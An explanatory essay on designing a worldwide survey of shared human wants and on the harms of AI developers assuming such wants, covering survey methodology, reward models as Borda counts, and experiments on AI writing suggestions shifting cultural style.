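For the 2025 World Risk Poll, Gallup interviewed people face to face in 93 countries and by telephone in 46. In China, it used a web survey of people who had signed up to online panels. It set quotas for age, sex, region and education, then weighted the answers to resemble the adult population. But people who never join such panels had no chance of taking part, and the ordinary margin of error doesn't apply. A global survey of wants that used the same methods would therefore have weaker evidence about China, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, than about Malawi.

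The median response rate was 73% in Southern Africa, where all the interviews were face to face, and 3% in Northern and Western Europe, where they were all by telephone. The error from nonresponse is the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the difference between them and those who do. If the two groups differ by 5 points on some want, the survey will be about 1.4 points off with a 73% response rate and 4.9 points off with a 3% response rate. Weighting by age, sex and education can remove part of this error, and people who don't respond may want much the same things as those who do. Even so, data from rich countries are not necessarily more reliable than data from poorer ones.

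People's answers also depend on how researchers reach them. In *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates*, Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui examined the Global Flourishing Study, an international survey of well-being that used both telephone and web interviews. People interviewed by telephone tended to report higher well-being, even within the same country. Twenty-three earlier studies had used the data without accounting for this, and their findings differed between the two methods.

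Gallup mostly interviews people by telephone in rich countries and in person in poorer ones. If a survey of shared wants did the same, researchers could easily mistake a difference caused by the telephone for a difference between cultures. They could measure the effect by randomly assigning people in perhaps ten countries to a visit, a call or a web form.

### What would they ask?

Researchers would first have to decide which sense of "want" they meant. A questionnaire mostly records stated preferences, and the several ways of asking for these differ mainly in how much they reveal about priorities.

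| Question type | Example | What researchers learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How important is it that your parents live with family, from 0 to 10? | Whether people say they want something, and how much | Priorities, if people rate everything highly |
| Ranking | Put these six wants in order | Which wants come first | The distance between wants, and whether people want the last one at all |
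| Best–worst choice | Which of these four matters most to you, and which least? | Much the same as a ranking, with less effort | The same things as a ranking |
| Forced trade-off | Would you choose a care home nearby, or one farther away with more nurses? | How much of one thing people would give up for another | Anything outside the options on offer |
| Open interview | What would a good old age be like? | People's reasons, and wants that nobody had thought to list | Wants that people hold but don't mention |

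Rankings and best–worst choices stop people from calling everything very important. Best–worst choices are also efficient, because picking the best and worst of four items settles five of the six possible pairs. Ranking ten items requires settling 45 pairs, which is hard to do over the telephone.

But neither method can establish that a want is shared. Someone who cares deeply about all six items can give the same ranking as someone who cares only about the first. The comparisons used to train a reward model have the same limitation. A survey of shared wants needs at least one question about each want on its own.

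Two daughters who both rank safety above togetherness could still choose differently, and forced trade-offs are the best way to find out how. Suppose people divide evenly between two care homes when one has two more nurses but is 30 minutes farther away. The typical person then values an extra nurse at about 15 minutes of travel. By changing the numbers, researchers can estimate this exchange rate in each country without relying on a scale from 0 to 10. But half an hour of travel by car isn't equivalent to half an hour on foot, and some people will find it offensive to trade their father's safety for convenience, even hypothetically.

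Researchers have limited time to ask questions. The World Risk Poll's questions have to fit into ten minutes, enough for about 30 questions at 20 seconds each. A sensible plan would begin with open interviews in many countries, because the survey can't show that a want is shared unless it asks about it. Anthropic's interviews suggest that an AI could conduct some of these interviews, though not with people who have never used an AI. The main survey could then ask about each want separately, followed by a few best–worst choices and trade-offs. A small random group could also get relevant facts and a week to think before answering again, which would bring their answers closer to informed preferences.

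### Would the questions mean the same thing in every language?

Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that Gallup translated the 2025 questionnaire into more than 130 languages. A translator worked from an English, French, Portuguese or Spanish version, and an independent reviewer who knew survey methods checked the result. Interviewers had to read out the translation exactly as written.

Before that, Gallup held long interviews with 90 people in eight countries to test whether they understood proposed new questions as intended. This is a good way to catch confusing questions, but the interviews averaged about 11 people per country and didn't cover most of the world's languages.

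Another common check is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the question back into English without seeing the original. It can miss serious mistakes. Suppose the first translator renders "care home" with a phrase that most local people associate with a charity for abandoned old people. The second translator, who knows what the survey is about, might well turn it back into "care home". The translation would pass the check, but people who said no would be objecting to abandoning their parents rather than to nursing care.

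A better check is to randomly give bilingual people either the English question or its translation. If 60% of those who see the English version would consider a care home, but only 35% of those who see the translation would, the wording probably caused the difference. Bilingual people tend to be better educated than average, so this check doesn't settle how everyone else understands the question.

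Researchers also have to choose which languages to write the questions in before translating them. All four of Gallup's starting languages come from Europe. Researchers looking for wants shared by the whole world should draft some questions in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin, then translate those into English.

### When can researchers compare the answers?

Even a perfect translation doesn't guarantee that a 7 in one country means the same as a 7 in another. Psychologists often describe an answer with this equation:

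answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The underlying value is what the researchers want to measure, such as how much someone wants their parents to live with family. The intercept is the answer they would expect from someone whose underlying value is zero. The loading is how much the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad mood.

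Suppose the average underlying value is 5 in three countries. In the first, the intercept is 1 and the loading is 1, so the average answer is 1 + 1 × 5 = 6. In the second, people tend to give high marks, which raises the intercept to 2 and the average answer to 7. In the third, the intercept is 1 but the question measures the want less well, so the loading is 0.6 and the average answer is 4. Researchers who compared the average answers would report that the three cultures differ, even though the average underlying value is the same in all of them.

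Measurement invariance rules this out. To compare averages between countries, researchers need equal intercepts and equal loadings. Equal loadings alone are enough for some other comparisons. For example, researchers could check whether the gap between religious and non-religious people is larger in one country than another, because each country's intercept cancels out when they subtract one group's average from the other's.

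Researchers can test for invariance if they ask several questions about the same want. Suppose the loadings are equal, and the averages on three questions are 7, 6 and 8 in one country and 6, 5 and 5 in another. The gap is one point on the first two questions but three points on the third, so the third probably has a different intercept in the second country. Averaging all three would give a gap of about 1.7 points, and leaving out the third would give 1 point. (This assumes that the two questions that agree are the sound ones, which isn't certain.)

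The test can miss a simple problem. If people in the second country avoid high numbers and answer one point lower on every question, all three gaps will be one point. The answers will look the same as if people there really wanted the thing less.

#### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues documented a case of this in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They compared how much say people in China and Mexico reported having in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for about 70 years and Chinese voters had no way to do the same.

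The respondents also rated invented people on the same scale. One was a man without clean drinking water who can't vote, believes nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and his colleagues used the invented people as fixed points for comparison, the order of the two countries reversed.

A survey of wants could use short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Researchers might describe a woman who turns down a good job abroad to stay near her parents, then ask respondents to rate how much she wants to be close to her family and how much they want to be close to theirs. Someone who rates her 9 and themselves 7 probably wants this less than someone who rates her 5 and themselves 6, even though their self-rating is higher.

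The method assumes that people understand each vignette in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to others. Both assumptions can fail. For example, if few women in a country can take a job abroad, readers there may see the woman in the story as unusually ambitious instead of unusually devoted. *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), by Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues, tested the assumptions on older people in England who had rated their own health, and rejected both, although one passed a weaker test. So vignettes are useful for detecting that a comparison is wrong, but risky to rely on for an exact correction.

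#### People who say yes to everything

Gallup uses mostly yes-or-no questions, which avoid the problem that some people prefer or avoid the extreme numbers on a scale. But some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, especially if disagreeing seems rude. Suppose 75% of a country wants something, but a random fifth of its people say yes to everything. The survey will find 0.8 × 75 + 20 = 80%. If a want must reach 80% to count as shared, this one will be counted by mistake.

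Researchers can detect a tendency to agree with everything by asking a random half of the sample the opposite question. Suppose 75% of people want something, but 20% of people say yes to any question, regardless of what they want. Then 0.8 × 75 + 20 = 80% of those asked the original question will say they want it, and 0.8 × 25 + 20 = 40% of those asked the opposite question will say they don't. The two results add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points are the people who agree with everything. Researchers can use that share to calculate the true 75%.

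### What if an honest answer is dangerous?

People also give answers to look good or stay safe. If her aunt is listening, a daughter might tell an interviewer that she would never use a care home for her parents. Honest answers may be much riskier under an authoritarian government. Gallup warns that people living under such governments may not speak openly, which can make their ratings too favourable.

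Researchers can't ask some questions in some countries. In at least seven countries, including Morocco, Niger and Tajikistan, the 2025 World Risk Poll left out a question about how much the government cares about people's wellbeing. In Saudi Arabia, it left out eight questions, five about whether people had experienced discrimination. A global survey of wants would therefore tend to have gaps on political freedom and equal treatment. If researchers calculate results without the missing answers, those wants may look more or less widely shared than they are, depending on what people there would have said. Some governments can also block the whole survey, because Gallup requires its local partners to obtain any government approval they need before they begin.

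A list experiment is one way to ask more safely. Half of the sample hears four harmless wants and reports only how many of them they hold. The other half hears the same four plus a sensitive one, such as choosing the government in free elections. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% of people hold the sensitive want. Researchers can tell whether a particular person in the second half holds it only if that person reports all five wants or none. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, though. With 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 3.1 for a direct question to all 1,000.

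A government might punish people just for taking part. Published data are another risk, because a village, an age and an occupation may be enough to identify someone. Researchers should remove such details and, in the most dangerous places, not do the survey at all, because missing data are better than getting someone arrested.

### Which wants would count as shared?

Even with flawless data, whether a want counts as shared depends on the rule. Suppose there are only three countries, and the survey finds the following:

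| | Country 1 (60% of people) | Country 2 (30%) | Country 3 (10%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want A | 90% | 88% | 86% | 89.0% |
| Want B | 99% | 98% | 55% | 94.3% |

Only A passes a rule that requires 80% in every country. But B has the higher total, at 94.3% (0.6 × 99 + 0.3 × 98 + 0.1 × 55), so only B would pass a rule that required 90% of all people. If researchers weighted the three countries equally, A would lead by 88% to 84%.

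Both results are correct. Almost twice as many people reject A as reject B, but those who reject A are spread fairly evenly across the three countries. Most of those who reject B live in the smallest country, where they are nearly half the population. The total gives every person equal weight, while the every-country rule stops large countries from outvoting small ones.

National borders are an odd basis for that protection, though, because the every-country rule gives Iceland a veto but gives none to a minority of 50 million people in India. A want can easily reach 80% support in a country even if most members of a minority reject it. If the minority is 8% of the population, a sample of 1,000 people will include about 80 of its members, and estimates for that group will have a margin of error of at least 11 points. Researchers would have to interview more members of such groups to measure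 their wants more precisely.

The every-country rule also becomes harder to pass as the number of countries grows, because a single unlucky sample is enough to fail a want. Suppose 82% of people in each of 140 countries want something, and clustering doubles the variance. Each country's result then has about a 12% chance of falling below 80%. On average, about 17 countries would fall short, so the want would almost certainly fail even though it meets the standard everywhere. One solution is to fail a want only when a country's result is clearly below 80%, after adjusting for the number of countries tested. But nearly any want could then pass if the samples were small and imprecise, so the rule should also set a minimum sample size.

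Most people can share each want on a list even if few people hold all of them. Suppose 95% of people hold each of 20 wants. If a different 5% reject each want, nobody holds all 20. If people's answers are independent across wants, about 36% do. The share reaches 95% only if the same 5% reject every want. Researchers should report how many people hold the complete list, which they can easily calculate from individual answers but not from published percentages.

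Any of these rules might be reasonable for some purpose, but researchers need to choose one before they see the results. Otherwise they can keep changing the threshold until a want they favour counts as shared.

### What would it cost?

*Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a £1 million grant for the current British part of the World Values Survey. The money can cover staff, travel and publicity as well as interviews, according to the funding notice summarised in Research Connect's *ESRC World Values Survey 2025 to 2027*. King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026) gives a total of around 5,500 respondents for this survey and its European counterpart. If about half of them belong to the World Values Survey, the grant comes to roughly £360 per person.

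Interviews seem to account for most of the cost. In *International Social Survey Programme 2025-2027 (invite only)*, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, offers up to £970,000 for another survey and expects up to £817,000 of that to go on data collection.

At £360 each, 140,000 interviews would cost about £50 million. That estimate is probably too high, since wages are much lower in most of the world than in Britain. At an average of £50 an interview, the total would be £7 million. The Global Flourishing Study began with $43.4 million for 22 countries, although it interviews the same people repeatedly.

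A more exact estimate is difficult because survey organisations define costs differently. Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Costs*, describe an analysis of contracts from a European survey of ageing in 28 countries. The fieldwork firms disagreed widely about which costs were fixed and which rose with the number of interviews. A planner who multiplied a "cost per interview" by 140,000 might therefore count a fixed cost, such as a training manual, thousands of times or leave it out.

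Researchers could avoid much of the expense by adding ten minutes of questions to an existing survey, as the World Risk Poll does. Using existing answers is cheaper still. Gallup lists a 12-month licence for its World Poll data at $35,000, though researchers would be limited to questions Gallup has already asked.

### Who should run it, and how often?

Gallup manages the World Poll centrally, so its questions and methods are fairly consistent. The World Values Survey relies on researchers in each country, who know the country better but have to raise the money for their own fieldwork, so a country's inclusion can depend on whether someone finds a sponsor. The World Values Survey's *Funding Partners* credits a single project at the University of Southampton with paying for the surveys in Tajikistan, Venezuela, Vietnam and Zimbabwe. Without that project, any conclusion about what people everywhere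 want might have had to leave out these four countries, which together have well over 100 million people.

A survey of shared wants should probably combine the two, with a central fund that pays national teams. Regional networks could help write the questions. The Asian Barometer, for example, includes research teams from 13 East Asian states and 5 South Asian countries, according to the University of Michigan. AI companies could reasonably contribute money, since they would use the results, but they shouldn't choose the questions, because they would benefit from a finding that people everywhere want what their products already do.

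The World Values Survey is meant to take place every five years, while Lloyd's Register Foundation repeats its poll every two years. More frequent surveys wouldn't necessarily reveal more. If each result has a margin of error of 4.4 points, the difference between two results has a margin of about 6.2. If support for a want fell by one point a year, two surveys of one country would have to be more than six years apart for researchers to be reasonably sure that support had fallen.

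A survey every five years seems often enough for lasting wants, such as keeping one's parents safe. What people want from AI may change much faster, so a yearly survey in a few dozen countries would suit questions about AI better. Each round should also be quick. The last full round of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, and its final update added Indian data from 2023, according to the European Values Study. A round of AI questions on that schedule would compare answers some countries gave before the release of ChatGPT with answers others gave after it.

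## What goes wrong when shared preferences are assumed?

A developer can avoid the cost of a global survey, which runs to millions of pounds, by assuming that people want much the same things. This assumption is harmless for many requests. Where people disagree, it can hurt those whose wants differ from what the developer assumed. Researchers have measured some of these harms much better than others.

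### How one score hides a disagreement

Suppose 100 people use an assistant that can give either frank or gentle answers. Frank answers make 60 of them better off by 1 unit each. The other 40 find frankness upsetting and are worse off by 3 units each. When the developers ask everyone which answer is better, 60 choose the frank one and 40 choose the gentle one. But giving everyone frank answers makes the group worse off by 60 units in total (60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60).

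Preference comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60 of 100 people always choose a frank answer and the other 40 always choose a less frank one. A reward model trained on their choices will score the frank answer about 0.4 points higher, because a lead of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance of being chosen. It would give the same scores if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and each picked the frank answer six times in ten. The scores therefore don't distinguish a split between two groups from mild indecision, and training pushes the language model towards frankness with everyone.

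The figure of −60 assumes that one person's loss of 3 is three times as large as another person's gain of 1, but nobody can measure feelings on a common scale. Asking what people would pay doesn't solve this, since £3 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The total would be positive if the 40 lost less than 1.5 units each. Someone who rejects all such comparisons can still say that 40 people got answers they didn't want, but not that frankness did more harm than good.

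*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This spares most users a minor annoyance, but poorer students miss information they badly need.

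### Why do reward models behave like a Borda count?

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or culture. They proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and on each ballot a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them. Similarly, the reward model ranks an answer by how often people prefer it to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

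Suppose the assistant can also give vague answers. The 60 people who like frankness rank gentle answers second and vague ones last. The other 40 rank gentle answers first, vague ones second and frank ones last.

| Answer | Preferred to frank | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

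Gentle answers now get the highest score, even though 60 of the 100 people still prefer frank ones. The result changed only because the developers added an option that nobody ranks first. What a reward model learns can therefore depend on which answers the developers happened to compare.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 pretended to like vague answers more than gentle ones, the average for gentle answers would fall to 40%, vague answers would rise to 50%, and frank answers would win with 60%.

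The Borda count depends only on how people rank answers, so it tends to give too little weight to strong feelings. Someone who ranks an answer above 95% of the alternatives adds the same amount to its score whether they slightly prefer it or desperately need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated this with some answers that were worth a great deal to half of the population and nothing to the other half, and others that were each worth the same to everyone. The divisive answers had the highest average value, but the reward model's scores followed the Borda count, which ranks them below many of the others. This isn't always bad, since a system that gave in to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

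In some cases the Borda count also ranks answers by their average benefit. It does so if the benefit to each person varies randomly around the average, in the same way for every answer. That may be roughly true of two ways to word a recipe, but it is false if frank answers divide people more than gentle ones do.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. If the 40 people lost 0.5 units each instead of 3, frankness would have a total effect of +40, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always correctly rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

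Later researchers have built on the result and questioned how far it applies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of this work, points out that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as frank answers do in the table. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's 2024 objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related answers and keeps changing while developers collect data. The proof also assumes that developers compare every pair of answers equally often, which they don't. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong, but not an exact predictor of what a real reward model will do.

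Siththaranjan and colleagues found some evidence in real data that hidden context matters. In their dataset, some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and used it to calculate how much of the variation came from hidden context. The share was 11% for the helpfulness data, 23% for the harmlessness data and 47% for the two combined. But those raters disagreed largely because they had different instructions. The experiment didn't measure how much a cultural minority loses, and the example of students who never hear about the Pell Grant is still hypothetical.

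### Do AI suggestions spread one society's habits?

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research review, warned that language models could impose a small group of developers' values on everyone else. It cites a 2022 finding that GPT-3, an early language model, leaned towards dominant American values on issues such as gun control. A model's leanings affect other societies only if people there accept them, and two experiments have tested whether they do.

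*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited online. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write without help. The rest saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key.

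The AI's suggestions made Indians' and Americans' writing more alike. The researchers converted each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Indians' writing moved further towards Americans' than the reverse. Suggestions brought Indians 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans who wrote without AI, and Americans 0.12 closer to Indians who wrote without AI.

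A simple program correctly guessed whether the writer was Indian or American 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with them. For the emails, which had no festivals or dishes to indicate the writer's nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

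Readers can lose cultural detail when writers accept suggestions. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family. Another, who accepted them, mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the piece with family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth, which would suit almost any festival.

These effects are fairly small, and the significance tests make some of them look more certain than they are. The similarity test treats 6,960 pairs of pieces as independent, although the pieces came from only 118 people.

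The evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about is weaker still. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians who had suggestions chose sushi, and none of those who wrote without them did. But even if the suggestions had no effect, all three people who chose sushi would be in the group with suggestions about one time in five. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same with suggestions (13.9%) as without (12.5%).

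*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, September 2026) reports a related experiment with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Participants wrote in their own languages and received complete drafts, so it isn't an exact replication. Each wrote three emails to an imagined boss: one alone, one with a direct draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, then counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words.

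Direct drafts reduced the count by 3.7 in Japanese emails and by 0.5 in American ones. Apologetic drafts raised it by 0.2 in Japanese emails and by 4.9 in American ones. Americans are therefore just as open to this influence as Japanese writers, and an AI that follows Japanese email conventions could change how Americans write to their bosses.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people keep most of whatever draft they are given. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Someone who keeps nearly all of a draft will move further from their usual style when the draft is further from it, even if they find the unfamiliar style no more persuasive. The researchers also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast in style, and left out anyone who didn't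 ask for both drafts, including 36% of the Americans.

Real products may spread one culture's habits to another less than the experiment suggests. When the researchers prompted three current models in Japanese, the drafts had about 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 when they prompted in English. A Japanese user might therefore get a draft in a fairly Japanese style by default. The Indians in the earlier experiment wrote in English, which gave GPT-4o less information about their culture.

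Indians also relied more on the suggestions, which supplied 53% of their text, compared with 42% of the Americans'. Sakai and colleagues report that *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference, and that people in that study relied on suggestions less after seeing a simple overview of the AI's biases. This hints that some people accept a foreign style because they haven't noticed it.

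Others may be happy to sound more American if it lets them write faster. The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and an Indian applying for a job in Chicago may want to sound American. The researchers measured changes in the text but not whether those changes hurt anyone. None of the Japanese employees sent their emails, so nobody knows whether a real boss would have taken offence.

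### Can a wrong guess come to look right?

An assistant can also influence people's choices in ways that make its mistaken assumptions look correct. Suppose 40% of families in a country would choose a care home for a frail parent, and the other 60% would rather keep the parent at home. An assistant built elsewhere recommends a care home to everyone, and 30% of the reluctant families follow the advice. Now 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58% of families choose a care home. Developers who check the recommendation against records of these choices will conclude that most families wanted a care home, and may train the next assistant on the same data.

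This can happen even if nobody's wants change. If some of the reluctant families also come to approve of the care home, even a survey will partly confirm the original guess. Developers could detect the problem by giving a random group of families no recommendation, since only 40% of that group would choose a care home.

The evidence for this loop gets weaker at each step. The two writing experiments are good evidence that people's writing moves towards an AI's style while they use it. There is also some evidence that their opinions can change. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and others in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues, and Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with similar results.

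It is much less clear whether such changes last. Sakai and colleagues observed each person in a single session, and say that nobody knows whether repeated use would change how people write without AI. They suggest that people who receive AI-assisted emails may adjust their own expectations and spread the new style further, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Neither experiment checked whether the altered text ended up in a later model's training data.

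People also resist suggestions when they already know what they want. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, no Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity GPT-4o suggested. Moving a parent into a care home matters far more than an essay about a celebrity, so the 30% in the example may be much too high. The loop is more dangerous when people have no firm view, such as on how to phrase an apology or which options to consider first.

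### Why is nationality a poor guide to one person?

A developer who gives every country its own defaults to avoid exporting American habits can replace one wrong assumption with another. Of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI, three named Christmas as their favourite festival, and 11 chose a public figure who wasn't Indian. An assistant that steered Indians towards Diwali and Indian celebrities would have annoyed quite a few of them.

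Statistics can make nationality look like a better guide to people's values than it is. When Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL, the survey-based dataset described earlier, they trained a program to guess which of five countries a person came from, using that person's answers to dozens of questions about values. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This accuracy does not mean that knowing a person's country is enough to predict their answers.

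Countries can be easy to tell apart by their people's answers, even though most of the variation in those answers lies within countries, because many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, 60% of people in one country say yes and 40% of people in another do, and that each person's answers are independent. Anyone who sees all 100 of a person's answers can guess the country by checking whether more than half are yes, and will be right about 98% of the time. But a guess at one answer based only on the person's country will be right 60% of the time.

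With a separate model for each country, the problem of the 60 and the 40 recurs within each country. Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country, and deliberately didn't ask which one they agreed with. The Indian evaluators' choice of the trained model therefore shows that it sounded more typically Indian to them, not that they would want its advice.

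Advice that fits the typical person can harm someone who isn't typical. For survey respondents who said that men should have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains replies that argue for that view. A model trained to match a country where the view is common might give such a reply to a woman who is deciding whether to go back to work. Agarwal and colleagues write that a model may stereotype people if it defaults to their country's average, but may erase real cultural differences if it ignores that average.

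Researchers have measured how language models caricature groups when they simulate survey answers, but none of the experiments here measured how often assistants misjudge real users because of their nationality, or how much harm this does them. Nationality can still be a reasonable basis for a first guess, since being right 60% of the time is better than tossing a coin. An assistant goes wrong when it keeps that guess after the user has said something that counts against it.

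### Can an AI still please almost everyone?

In his post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that these conflicts make the usual talk of alignment misleading. He claims that researchers tend to imagine either one user or the whole of humanity, while most AI systems will serve groups in between, whose members want different things. For example, a household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Miller argues that if people aren't aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align an AI with "humans in general".

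A commenter named Charlie replied that it was fine for ordinary AI systems to serve whoever bought them. Charlie was more concerned about a future AI powerful enough to shape the whole world, and thought that people's disagreements didn't make aligning one impossible. The world could be better "in ways that would please almost everyone", and an AI could make those improvements without attempting the impossible ones. For example, it should save someone who is dying of cancer.

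Miller accepted this in principle but doubted it would work in practice. He pointed out that people can't even agree to spend much public money on longevity research. He wrote that billions of people believe death is natural and necessary, and might see an AI that invented regenerative medicine as evil. He was less pessimistic elsewhere in the discussion, noting that people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, and assault worse than theft.

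Charlie and Miller were partly talking about different decisions. Each cancer patient can accept or refuse treatment without having to persuade anyone else about the value of long life. A government that pays for longevity research spends everyone's taxes and may change how long careers last and when people inherit. Many people who would gladly see the patient cured could reasonably object to the government funding this research.

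An AI may have to choose between several improvements that would each please everyone. Suppose a ministry can afford either more home nurses or more care homes. Home nurses would benefit 60% of families by 3 units each and the rest by 1, while care homes would benefit the 60% by 1 and the rest by 3. Either plan would make every family better off, so Charlie is right that the ministry can please everyone, but that isn't enough to decide between the plans.

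Even if "almost everyone" welcomes a change, say 99% of the world's population, about 80 million people don't, and they may care about it far more than the others do. In the same discussion, another commenter said that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. Miller replied that focusing on such easy cases could distract researchers from conflicts between families, companies, religions and countries, which powerful AI might make worse.

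Charlie's reply is enough when the decision is to avoid an outcome that nearly everyone would hate, or when people can refuse an offer with little harm to others. It is also enough when an AI does a job for its owner without much effect on anyone else. Charlie's example of such an AI, one that someone buys to run traffic lights, doesn't really fit, because it affects every driver and pedestrian in the area.

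For larger decisions, Charlie suggested starting with the designers' idea of human values, with help from a random sample of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The AI would then revise that idea as it observed and interacted with people. Revising the idea is better than leaving it fixed, but the process starts with an unrepresentative group, and later observations may partly reflect what the AI has already encouraged people to do. Correcting the result can also go wrong. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI that had correctly worked out what humanity wants, until someone at Google decided the answer looked too Western and replaced parts of it with their own idea of what non-Western people want.

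The robot in Miller's household could call an ambulance when the grandparent falls, without settling any of the family's arguments. But deciding whether the grandparent should move into a care home would mean settling one, because someone may be unhappy whatever the robot recommends.

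## Would a want that everyone shares be a good aim for AI?

A perfect survey might find that 98% of the world's adults want frail parents to be safe and free from pain. Developers would then know something important about people, but not yet what an AI should do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the 18th-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Developers would take the same step if they went from "nearly everyone wants this" to "an AI should bring it about", and more polling wouldn't justify it.

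Developers need an extra premise to conclude from the survey that AI should satisfy a widely shared want. They might hold that satisfying a want nearly everyone has is good, because people are better off when they get what they want. Or they might hold that acting on such a want is legitimate, because it imposes nothing on anyone. An action can be good or legitimate without being both. A government that secretly medicated the water supply to prevent dementia might do a lot of good without having any right to do it. Conversely, a town that votes for an ugly statue has the right to put it up even if it benefits nobody.

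Some alignment researchers already use a formal version of the premise. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, they appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the AI should too. Combined with some assumptions about rational choice, this implies that the AI should rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which are numbers that represent people's preferences. The unanimity assumption seems almost too weak to dispute, but it applies only when everyone agrees, and surveys show near-unanimity at best, only among respondents.

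### What if nearly everyone wants to exclude someone?

If 95 people in a town of 100 want to expel the other five because of their religion, that want would pass most tests for being shared. If the expulsion makes each of the 95 better off by 0.1 units and each of the five worse off by 10, the town loses 40.5 units in total (9.5 − 50). But if the 95 dislike their neighbours more and gain 1 unit each, the town gains 45 (95 − 50). A developer whose only premise was that satisfying wants is good would then have to help with the expulsion, and most people would give up the premise rather than accept that.

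One fix is to count only what people want for their own lives, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences. This would exclude the wish to be rid of the neighbours, but also the daughter's wish for her father to be safe. The townspeople could also express a want about their own lives by saying that they each want to live on a street where everybody shares their religion. A developer who keeps the daughter's wish and discards the town's is making a moral judgment that can't be derived from a survey of wants.

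The premise about legitimacy works better here, because expelling the five people imposes something on them. But the answer then depends on their right to stay, which they would have however many neighbours wanted them gone.

A less dramatic version can happen in training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice some form of discrimination, an AI trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest that developers could choose annotators from the groups most at risk, who also tend to know more about the harm.

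### What if people have learned to want less?

Sometimes the people who lose out share the want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it shrinks to fit what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with less.

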